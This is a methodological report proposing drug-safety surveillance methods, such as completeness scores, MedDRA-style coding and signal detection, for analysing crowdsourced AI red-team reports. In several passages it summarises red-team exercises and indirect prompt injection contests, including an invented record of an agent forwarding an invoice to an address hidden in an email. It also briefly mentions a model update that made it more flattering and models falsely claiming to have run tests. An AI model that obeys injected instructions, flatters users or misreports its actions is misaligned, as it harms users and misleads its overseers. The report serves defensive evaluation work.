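# Finding recurring model failures in large pools of crowdsourced red team reports, with methods from drug safety surveillance

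## Red team reports and drug safety reports: what is being compared

In the AI industry, red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail so that its developer can find its weaknesses. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws". Developers use their own staff and hired specialists for this. Since 2023, many have also opened their models to crowds, with thousands of people at a hacker convention or on a website with a prize fund trying to get a model to break its rules. These events produce many reports of models misbehaving, written by people of very different skill about many model versions. Someone then has to work out which reports describe a one-off output and which point to a systemic weakness, meaning a failure that recurs across prompts, users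 or models because of a common cause.

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem since the 1960s. Once a medicine is on sale, patients, clinicians and manufacturers report side effects that they suspect it caused. This is called spontaneous reporting, and pharmacovigilance is the science of detecting and assessing drug harms that developed around it. There are tens of millions of these reports. They are largely voluntary, often incomplete and sometimes wrong, but regulators still find real side effects in them every year.

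Several researchers have proposed applying the idea to AI. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues for a government-run system that collects reports of harm from AI products already in use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares the US vaccine reporting system with possible counterparts for a chatbot, a loan algorithm and a medical note-taking tool. Both proposals concern ordinary users of released products. Dai and colleagues put red teaming in a different category because it often happens before release and draws on chosen groups instead of everyone a system affects. Each part of the comparison with red team reports therefore needs its own justification.

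### What a red teamer hands in

A red teamer tries to make an AI model fail in order to expose its weaknesses. Each logged try is an attempt, whether or not it worked. A report is a submitted account of one suspected failure. It typically includes the text the red teamer sent, the model's response and a claim about what was wrong with the response. In drug safety, a report is an account of one suspected side effect. A pool is all the reports that analysts gather to analyze together, from one exercise or several.

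A single report is weak evidence about a model, even when the transcript is genuine and the failure is serious. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a violation on the next. Suppose a prompt makes a model fail in 2% of runs, and fifty people each send it once. The chance that at least one of them sees a failure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If that person reports it, a reader cannot distinguish the report from one about a prompt that fails in 90% of runs, because each report contains only one prompt and one bad response. Conversely, one in ten people who try the 90% prompt once will see nothing wrong and may move on.

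AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* describes the group's 2023 contest as a hunt for single examples of bad behaviour. It acknowledges that such examples show testers where to look but are not a proper evaluation. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people tested one model, OLMo, at the follow-up event in 2024. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered this higher threshold a step in the right direction.

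More attempts also find more failures, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, tested models against a stock of attacks that had already worked on some model. With a single query per target behaviour, models broke policy on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the figure was nearly 100% for most models. The stock held 4,700 attacks for 44 behaviours, a little over a hundred each, so the extra queries probably added new wording as well as new random samples of the model's output.

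### The size and variety of existing pools

The first large public red team exercise took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight large language models, on 21 topics ranging from cybersecurity to misinformation and human rights, according to the organisers' summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It puts the total at more than 165,000 messages, which is about ten per conversation. Each contestant had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*.

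ITPro Today reported 2,702 submissions, or roughly one for every six conversations. Judges accepted 76% of submissions that claimed faulty maths, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation. The eight systems were not equivalent, since some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model plus additional safety layers. The organisers did not label the responses by vendor, so the data lack the equivalent of the drug's name in a side-effect report, and an analyst cannot tell whether one model fails in a particular way more often than the rest.

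Three public exercises in 2024 were smaller and had quite different targets. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran all three with government partners, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in the one that ran online in September and October. Any adult US resident could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tested three language models by trying to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

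The organisers then picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at the CAMLIS security conference in October. The red teamers there tested office software and other products from four model owners, including one that can generate video from text, and worked through six risk categories from a NIST framework. A challenge on bias across nine countries and their languages, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, followed late in the year. A spoiler for a television series and an ethnic stereotype in a regional language both count as "failures" under the rules of the exercise that found them, so pooling the two takes some care.

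The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Zou and colleagues describe, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform of the security company Gray Swan. Participants attacked agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, in simulated settings. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to violate its policy, for instance by disclosing private data or taking a forbidden action. The prize pool was $171,800. Automated judges ruled first, and human experts from the UK and US government AI institutes heard appeals.

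The most useful pool for this report comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Over three weeks, 464 participants tested 13 models in 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use business or household tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused a specified harmful action and left no clue in the agent's final answer to the user.

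The organisers counted chats, submissions and successes separately, whereas other exercises combine them. A "chat" was one try against one model, with no judging. A "submission" was a try that the participant asked to have judged after seeing the response. After exact duplicates were removed, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Here, chats are called attempts and submissions are called reports. About a quarter of attempts became reports, and about one report in eight was judged a success.

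These counts supply the denominator needed to calculate a rate, which is the number of uses or attempts from which the reports arose. The analyst has to say which denominator was used, because 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In the 2025 challenge, 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4%, but Zou and colleagues give an average success rate of 12.7% because they define the rate over user sessions. Anyone comparing rates from different exercises should check the unit before drawing conclusions about the models.

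### Why drug regulators rely on reports at all

Regulators need voluntary reports of suspected side effects partly because the controlled trials that drug companies run before approval may be too small to reveal rare ones. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before its approval in the European Union between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

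If a harm affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the fifty people with one prompt. Among 1,787 patients, a harm that affects one in 1,000 has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, and a harm that affects one in 10,000 has a 16% chance. Among 333 patients, the chance for the rarer harm falls to about 3%. Yet if ten million people took the drug, the rarer harm would injure a thousand of them. A harm that appears once may also go unrecognized, since a single heart attack among 1,787 people may have nothing to do with the drug.

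Besides their limited size, trials often exclude vulnerable patients, take place in tightly controlled settings and may end before slow-developing harms emerge, as Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, summarised a study of 222 new drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years after approval, 32% of them had a new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent boxed warning or an official safety notice.

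The same arithmetic applies to a developer's tests before release, but a popular chatbot can handle more conversations in a day than any drug has patients. A failure too rare to appear in ten thousand test prompts can still occur often in use.

### The databases, and the route from report to decision

The largest collection of drug reports is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization. It dates from 1968 (Brand and colleagues, *VigiBase*). Barrett and colleagues, who work at the centre, say it held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026. In the United States, FAERS (the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) has collected reports on drugs and biological products. VAERS (the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects reports on vaccines.

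*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found 26.3 million reports in FAERS and 2.7 million in VAERS at the end of 2025. Adding these totals to VigiBase's would count many reports twice. After removing duplicates, the study found that more than half of each American database was also in VigiBase.

The American names are now partly out of date, though most of the research literature still uses the name FAERS. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace FAERS and several other databases and to display the VAERS data. In *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool* (2026), the FDA said it had been processing about six million reports a year across seven databases, and promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The launch did not change companies' duties to report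 (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

Each record in these databases reports a suspicion that a medicine caused a side effect. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns in *How to understand data on side effects* that analysis often finds no link between the two. Analysts look for a signal, which is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) list the limits of such data as under-reporting, the lack of proper controls and the scarcity of information on how many people took each drug. They conclude that analysts can learn associations from the data but not causes. Without knowing how many people took a drug, nobody can calculate from VigiBase how frequent a side effect is, as Bechtel explains in *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse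 Drug Reactions*.

The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) covers the European Union's database of drug safety reports, which received 1,765,581 reports about medicines in use during 2025. Computers turned the accumulated data into 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances, and assessors at the agency and in national authorities checked these for anything unusual. The agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals for the medicines it monitors. Assessors first decide whether a potential signal has enough evidence to justify further work. A designated expert or member state must then confirm it before it goes to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee.

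That committee took up 60 confirmed signals in 2025. For 26, it recommended a change to the product information that doctors and patients read. Another 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a formal review of the product, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. These figures are not successive subsets of one pool of reports, because the 60 include signals about medicines that national authorities monitor, which fall outside the 1,201, and some signals began in the scientific literature. The proportions still give a fair idea of the work, which starts with well over a million reports and ends with a few dozen decisions. One of the year's signals concerned elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. EudraVigilance data were central to the assessment of that signal, and the European Commission then triggered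 the formal review.

### Lining the two up

The table pairs each element of drug safety reporting with its counterpart in red teaming. "Failure type" is the coded category of what the model did wrong.

| Drug safety | Red teaming | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model version | Well, if the version is on record. What users meet may be a model plus filters, and a developer can change either without changing the product's name. |
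| Adverse event | Failure type | Fairly well. Medicine has an agreed dictionary of events; red team exercises mostly write their own lists. |
| Patient | Conversation | Loosely. Patients exist before the drug and differ in age and illness. A red teamer creates the conversation, and may create hundreds. |
| Prescriptions | Attempts | Well as a denominator, though attempts vary far more in how hard they push. |
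| Patient, clinician or company that reports | Red teamer | Poorly. The red teamer brings about the event as well as reporting it. |
| Database such as VigiBase | Pool | Well in form. Pools are smaller, and each exercise has its own rules. |
| Signal | Signal | Very well. In both fields it is a reason to investigate. |
| New warning, restriction or withdrawal | Retraining, new filter, changed documentation or withdrawal | Fairly well. |

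The row for patients will cause the most problems. Drug safety statistics treat each case as a more or less independent event in a different patient, but two hundred conversations by one determined person are not independent. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on their results.

### Three differences that change the analysis

*Red teamers intend the failure.* Patients don't take a drug in order to be harmed by it, so when reports of liver damage accumulate for one drug, they have some connection, however distorted, with harm in ordinary use. Red team reports reflect what the organisers asked for and paid for. The 2025 challenge gave prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first, and each of these rewards affects where participants put their effort. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper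 bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and decline to interpret them as frequencies of real attacks, partly because participants knew more about the agent's situation than most attackers would.

Deliberate and accidental failures differ less for some failure types than for others. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event observed that people talk to chatbots much as the successful contestants did, so innocent users may lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. A red team pool may therefore provide some evidence about such factual errors in everyday use, but it provides almost none about how often users will meet an attack that took a specialist two days to build.

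*Organisers can log the attempts.* This gives red teaming a clear advantage over drug safety reporting. VigiBase has no count of the people who took a drug and came to no harm, and many of the statistical methods used in drug safety exist to work around that gap. The 2026 competition counted every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. With such a log, an analyst can compute each model's failure rate directly and may not need those methods. However, a company that receives reports through an open web form will usually have only the reports. Logging also doesn't guarantee that every failure gets counted. In the 2026 competition, participants never asked for a verdict on three quarters of their attempts, and a violation that the participant overlooked was logged as just another attempt. Reporting bias, meaning any difference between what happens and what gets reported, can therefore remain even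 when a contest logs every attempt.

*Testers can re-run a failure.* A tester with the exact prompt and access to the same model version can run it a hundred times in minutes and learn whether the failure occurs in 2% of runs or 90%. A doctor who suspects that a drug damaged a patient's liver cannot repeat the treatment from the same starting point. Testers can also try the prompt on models that no participant attacked, which has no equivalent in drug safety. Zou and colleagues ran their collected attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, and found that many still worked.

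Testers can check a red team report only while the model it describes is still available in the same form. Developers retire versions and change filters and hidden instructions without notice, so a report that a tester could have checked in March may be impossible to check by June. After that, as with an old drug report, only similar reports can support it.

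## What a report must record before it can be pooled

Once a developer retires a model, testers have only what the red teamer wrote down. An analyst who combines reports from five exercises also depends on the original records, because nobody can recover ten thousand missing version numbers a year later. Drug regulators deal with this by requiring very little for a report to be valid, then trying to get the many other details that make it useful.

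### The drug safety case report

The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) took effect on 18 March 2026. Under it, a valid report needs an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product, and a suspected reaction or other reportable observation, such as an overdose.

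"Identifiable" means only that a real person exists. The patient's age group, sex or initials are enough, as is the reporter's profession or city, but a social media username alone is not. Reporters may remain anonymous if the company knows that an individual is behind the report. A message that "a few patients" fell ill is not yet a case, because the company must first connect the reaction to a specific patient. This helps companies avoid counting a case twice, check that it is authentic and ask further questions. The guideline does not require an identifiable patient for near misses, such as a medication error that someone caught in time.

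Organisations exchange reports as structured files in a format called E2B. ICH (2013) divides the format into an administrative part, covering the source and sender, and a part about the patient, the reaction and the drug. Each file carries the sender's own number, a worldwide case number and the date of the latest information, so recipients can recognise a case and find its newest version. The FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* has required companies to use the current version, E2B(R3), since 1 October 2026.

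Companies must keep the reporter's own wording in addition to the coded fields, and separately label any evaluation of their own. They also write a narrative that a reader can follow without other documents, ideally with events in the order the patient experienced them.

First reports often lack important details, so companies ask the reporter for more. The European Medicines Agency gives priority to cases that are both serious and unexpected, meaning the product information doesn't already describe the reaction. Companies have 15 days to report urgent cases. New medical information gives them another 15 days to submit a follow-up report, but correcting their own mistake does not.

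### Scoring completeness by multiplication

A valid report can still be nearly useless. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, introduced a score for how much usable information a report in VigiBase contains. It starts at 1 and falls by a fixed percentage for each missing item:

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

Pᵢ is the penalty if item i is missing, and zero if it is present. The penalty is 50% for the time between starting the drug and the reaction. It is 30% each for the reason for treatment, the outcome, the patient's age and the patient's sex, and 10% each for dose, country, the reporter's profession, report type and free-text comments. Three medically trained experts agreed on these weights based on how much each item helps in judging whether the drug caused the reaction.

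A report missing the time to reaction and the patient's age scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A report missing everything scores 0.5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.07. Multiplying the penalties means a single gap can lower the score a lot, but the total can't fall below zero. Subtracting all of them would take away 220%. When a report lists several suspect drugs or reactions, the final score is the average over all drug–reaction pairs.

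Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. A report can have two gaps that each lower its score by 10% (0.81), but not three (0.73) or a single gap that lowers it by 30% (0.7). Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports from January 2007 to January 2012 met this standard. Panajotovikj and Mestres give a mean score of 0.38 for reports since 2015.

The score measures how much information a report contains, not whether that information is true or supports the suspicion. It has also proved good at exposing faults in data transfer. In 2011 the average for American reports dropped from 0.45 to 0.30 because the files gave the unit of age in the wrong format and VigiBase treated every age as missing. A low average for Italian reports led to the discovery that they were arriving without outcomes, and the Italian authorities resubmitted all their reports.

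More complete reports also seem easier to judge. *Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by the same group that reports with at least a possible causal link scored higher for completeness than reports in which assessors could not judge the cause.

### The fields a red team report needs

The four drug safety elements have direct counterparts in a red team report: a code for the red teamer, a specific conversation, a model version, and an output with the rule it allegedly breaks. A complaint that a chatbot "keeps giving dangerous advice" is insufficient because it doesn't identify a specific conversation, just as "a few patients" doesn't identify a specific patient. A red team report must also record how the red teamer accessed the model, the system prompt and safeguards in place, and the number of tries.

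A report must record the exact model version, not just the product's name, because without it analysts cannot compare models, re-run the failure or tell whether a fix worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering. Reports from the week before and the week after would concern different systems with the same name.

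The access route is how the red teamer reached the model, whether through the developer's website, its programming interface (API) or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, notes that people can use Claude through all three, in several versions and modes, but most forms record only the model's name. If the route is missing, an apparent difference between two models may arise because one was tested on a website with filters and the other through an API without them.

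A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. Testers who do not know the system prompt, or which filters were on, cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in its instructions. Outsiders often cannot see either, but they can report the time and a conversation identifier, which may help the developer find both in its logs.

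The full transcript includes earlier turns, any web pages or emails the model read, its tool calls, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Without it, testers cannot repeat the failure, coders cannot check its category, and software has no text to compare when looking for duplicates or clusters. A screenshot of the final answer may omit the turn that made the failure possible.

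The number of tries, including those where the model did not fail, gives the denominator for a failure rate. The red teamer should also record how they decided when to stop. Suppose a prompt fails in 10% of runs, and everyone repeats it until the first failure, then reports one failure in n tries. Those reported rates will average about 26%, because some people see a failure on the first try and report 100%. Dividing everyone's total failures by everyone's total tries gives about 10%, but only if people who gave up also submit their counts.

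A report should cite the rule that was allegedly broken and its version. Otherwise, coders cannot tell a broken law from a broken contest instruction, and analysts may pool the two. The report should also record the red teamer's claim and the judge's verdict in separate fields, just as drug companies separate the reporter's words from their own assessment.

Each report also needs a reporter code, which shows which reports come from the same person so that analysts do not treat them as independent. Longpre and colleagues use a one-way hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. Anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for matches, so the calculation should include a secret key. Organisers who want to recognise the same person across their pools then have to share that key or let a trusted third party assign the codes.

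### A completed record

The record below is invented. Its penalties are illustrative and adapted from the vigiGrade method. Organisers would need to adjust them by checking which reports testers and analysts could use.

| Field | Entry | Penalty if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | RT-0417, version 2 (adds 25 repeat runs) | None |
| Model version | Model A, release of 14 September 2026 | 50% |
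| Access route | API, through the contest website | 30% |
| System prompt and safeguards | Email assistant prompt, version 3, text attached; input filter on, output filter off | 30% |
| Transcript | User's message, email the agent read, two tool calls and final answer attached; temperature 1.0 | 50% |
| Tries | This prompt: 25 runs, number fixed in advance, 4 failures. Earlier wordings: 11 runs, no failures | 30% |
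| Rule and claim | Contest rule 7, version 1: no forwarding to addresses the user did not supply. Claim: "It sent the invoice to the address hidden in the email." Verdict: violation | 30% |
| Reporter code | P-0192 | 30% |
| Date and other recipients | 2 October 2026, 14:10 UTC; also sent to the developer | None |

This record scores 1. Its 25 runs give a failure rate of 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 36%, so the failure is clearly repeatable but its frequency is still uncertain. If the same red teamer had used a web form and given only the model's family name, with no system prompt and no count of tries, the record would score 0.7³, or 0.34, assuming a vague version lowers the score by 30% instead of 50%.

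The vigiGrade weights reflect what an assessor needs to judge one case. Analysts of a pool need different weights because they also have to know which reports are independent. The reporter code therefore has a weight of 30%, even though it adds little when checking a single report.

### FLARE-AI and the forms in use

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting forms and proposals from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's security form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to 20. Only three allowed anonymous reports.

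They also consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Red teamers and security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws that they had found earlier. The survey and consultation pointed to five design challenges:

- Researchers often do not know that a reporting channel exists, or what happens to a report afterwards.
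- Forms accept different kinds of problem and classify them in incompatible ways.
- Forms ask for different details and often omit those that recipients need to set priorities.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so reporters must fill in several forms.
- Few forms give guidance on child sexual abuse material, where even submitting the evidence may be a crime.

FLARE-AI, their open-source form, first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities. The other yes/no answers determine which further questions appear. The form has six core fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter can download the result as a machine-readable file or send it to several developers, security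 agencies and databases at once.

This should save reporters work, but the core fields are better suited to handling one flaw than to pooling many. They cover the reporter, system, type of flaw, description, impact and time. Statistical evidence and steps to reproduce the flaw are optional, and the core fields don't include the number of tries. In the published sample record, the version field contains only "GPT-3.5-Turbo", and the field for the system's name lists ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's Playground together. The free text names two other models, ada and babbage, which a program that counted reports by the version field would miss.

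FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so the organisations that receive them have to do any pooling. A report submitted to five organisations becomes five copies, and if those organisations later merge their data, they will need the report's identifier to recognise the duplicates. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up the response.

### Easy reporting against usable detail

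Red teamers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would put people off, while developers wanted enough detail to act on. Drug safety has some evidence on this trade-off. The E2B format can hold far more information than the format it replaced, yet Bergvall and colleagues found that only 11% of E2B reports were well documented, compared with 22% in the older format. Among E2B reports submitted through VigiFlow, an online reporting tool, 29% were well documented.

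Reports from patients and other non-professionals varied even more. Worldwide, 4% were well documented, compared with over 60% in Denmark, where the online tool for patients is easy to use and concentrates on the key facts. Italy and Spain also did well with largely paper-based systems, because regional staff contacted reporters for missing details. These countries differ in many other ways, so the figures do not prove what made the reports better, but they give little support to the idea that longer forms produce fuller answers.

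A contest platform can avoid most of the conflict by recording the version, settings, transcript and tries automatically. The red teamer then only has to write the claim and choose the rule. An open web form cannot do this, and its users may not know which model they were using. After consulting users, Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option, since a forced guess puts a false model name into the pool.

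Recipients can also ask for information in stages. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a European Commission template in which the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive one. A red team form could likewise start with the model, transcript and claim, and leave the repeat runs to the recipient. This works only if the recipient does those runs before the model changes.

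### Why organisations keep reports to themselves

Drug companies have a legal duty to report. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues note that its definition mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. Developers can therefore usually choose whether to share a red team finding that hurt nobody.

Developers have commercial reasons not to share reports. A report may embarrass the company, reveal a proprietary system prompt or help a competitor fix the same weakness for free. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when an attack could plausibly work on several companies' models.

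Privacy is another obstacle, because transcripts can contain names, emails and files. Removing names does not always protect people, since attackers can sometimes identify them from the remaining details. Companies also limit how long they keep conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation, but agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If a report includes only a conversation identifier, the conversation may no longer exist.

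A collection of working attacks would also be a security risk, because it would be useful to attackers. This is one reason FLARE-AI has no central store. Its design would also give developers the full technical details but give incident databases only the public part.

Drug safety databases already pool partial records. National centres may hold more information than they pass to VigiBase, and Christ and colleagues note that the tables researchers extract from VigiBase leave out the free text. AI developers could share model versions, failure types, counts and reporter codes while withholding the transcripts. Analysts could then compare failure rates across companies, but they could not re-run a failure or look for similar wording.

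Sharing redacted transcripts would restore some of that ability, but changing a name or an email address changes the model's input and may make the failure disappear. Testers should therefore run both versions while they still have the original and the same model, and record how often each one produces the failure.

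## Coding free-text findings with a shared dictionary

Analysts cannot count how often a failure was reported until all reports of it use the same term. If one red teamer writes that a model "made up a court case", another reports a "hallucinated precedent" and a third reports "fake citations", a program that counts phrases would find three failures with one report each. Coding solves this by assigning each free-text description a term from a fixed list. Drug safety uses MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which first appeared in March 1999.

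Medical wording also varies widely. *CTG-DB* (2026), a project to make side-effect data comparable across trials, found 138,032 distinct descriptions in the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 18% matched a MedDRA term exactly, rising to 59% with software that allowed small differences in wording. Red teamers share no training or vocabulary, so their descriptions probably vary even more.

### From a reporter's words to an organ system

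O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, describe the dictionary's five levels in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*. Lowest level terms stay close to what people write, including synonyms and alternative spellings. Each belongs to a preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept. Preferred terms are grouped into high level terms, then high level group terms, and finally 27 system organ classes, such as cardiac disorders.

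*Generalizing over Long Tail Concepts for Medical Term Normalization* (2022) gives the example of a patient who reports that they "feel like crap". The coder chooses only the lowest level term, "feeling unwell", because the dictionary already assigns that term to every level above it. "Feeling unwell" belongs to the preferred term "malaise", which is grouped under asthenic conditions, then general system disorders, and finally the organ class for general disorders.

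MedDRA version 23.1, from September 2020, had 24,571 preferred terms and 48,713 lowest level terms. *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding* (Naskar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 74,359 entries.

Analysts usually count preferred terms. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, uses them to describe adverse events in its public database. A preferred term can belong to several organ classes. Pneumonia, for example, is both an infection and a lung disease. Each term has only one primary class, so summary tables count each event once.

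The hierarchy can separate terms that an analyst might want to count together. Low blood sugar, for example, can enter a database as "hypoglycaemia", a diagnosis, or as "blood glucose decreased", a test result. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) warns that a side effect can look rarer than it is if analysts leave such terms ungrouped. Standardised MedDRA Queries are lists of preferred terms that relate to one condition, whether they describe symptoms, diagnoses or test results. Some have a narrow version, for finding cases that very probably involve the condition, and a broad version that misses fewer cases but includes more irrelevant ones. The FDA has written 104 further queries.

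Coders also need rules for ambiguous reports. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes a 45-page manual under which coders must not infer a diagnosis from symptoms. They code "cut her own wrist" as "self-inflicted laceration", and may enter a suicide attempt only if the report clearly states that suicide was the purpose. This prevents guessing, but as Schroll and colleagues point out, it also makes suicide attempts harder to find.

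Red team coders face the same choice when a model falsely claims to have run a test. They can code it as "false statement about its own actions", which describes the transcript, or as "deception", which adds a claim about why the model made the statement. The first code is safer, but anyone studying deception then needs a query that retrieves reports with either code.

### Two ways to lose twelve reports

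Suppose a pool holds 1,000 reports about each of four models. Model A has a systemic weakness that makes it invent legal citations, and 12 of its reports describe this. The other three models have 3 such reports between them. If all 15 reports share one code for invented legal citations, that code appears in 1.2% of model A's reports and 0.1% of the others', a twelvefold difference.

Now suppose the dictionary has no such code, or has several that overlap. Coders could reasonably put three of model A's reports under each of four codes: "hallucination", "fabricated source", "incorrect legal information" and "unsafe professional advice". If these codes contain no other reports about model A, analysts who examine only codes with at least five reports for a model will examine none of the four.

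A very broad code causes the opposite problem. Suppose all 15 reports go under "misinformation", together with 300 other reports about model A and 900 about the other models. The code then covers 31.2% of model A's reports and 30.1% of the other models' reports, a difference too small to prompt an investigation.

Schroll and colleagues describe something like the first error in a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. Coders filed some cases of suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability" and others under aggression or worsening depression. The trial's investigators at first declared the drug generally well tolerated. The miscoding appeared deliberate, but careless coders working from a list of overlapping terms could produce the same result.

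Coders should use narrow codes, which analysts can later group with queries. Merging narrow codes takes seconds, but splitting a broad one requires rereading every report assigned to it. Analysts should write the queries before looking at the counts for each model, since someone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that makes some model look bad.

### How often coders disagree

Schroll and colleagues searched for studies of how consistently people code side effects in trials and found only one. In that study, two experienced coders, both new to MedDRA, independently coded 260 events and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. They disagreed on about 5% higher in the hierarchy, so many of the disagreements were between neighbouring terms. In a sample of 1,640 events from the same study, around 10% of the codes were inaccurate.

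*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* reports a more favourable figure, with an expert reviewer judging the MedDRA code appropriate for 97% of 3,234 entries that patients had written in their own words. But this test is easier than independent coding, because the reviewer was assessing codes that someone had already chosen. Two people can each accept "malaise" for an entry that they would have coded differently from scratch.

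Results are much worse for SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary for medical records. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* cites a study in which three professional coding companies agreed on only 33% of concepts. In another, agreement among three physicians was 44% with one program for searching terms and 53% with another. Red team coders should therefore all use the same search tool as well as the same list.

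When a failure type is rare, even a low rate of coding errors can hide most of the difference between models, even if the rate is the same for every model. In the example above, suppose coders correctly label all the invented legal citations but also put 1% of all other reports under that code by mistake. Model A then has about 22 reports under the code and the other three have about 33. The shares become 2.2% and 1.1%, so a twelvefold difference shrinks to a twofold one.

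Coding errors that favour one model can make models appear to differ when they don't. Organisers can reduce this risk by removing the model's name from each report before anyone codes it. That won't always work, since some models name themselves in their answers or have a recognisable style.

### Language models as coders

Paying people to code tens of thousands of reports is expensive, so organisers will probably want a language model to do most of it. Published results for language model coding range from poor to excellent, and much of the difference seems to come from how many codes the model has to choose from.

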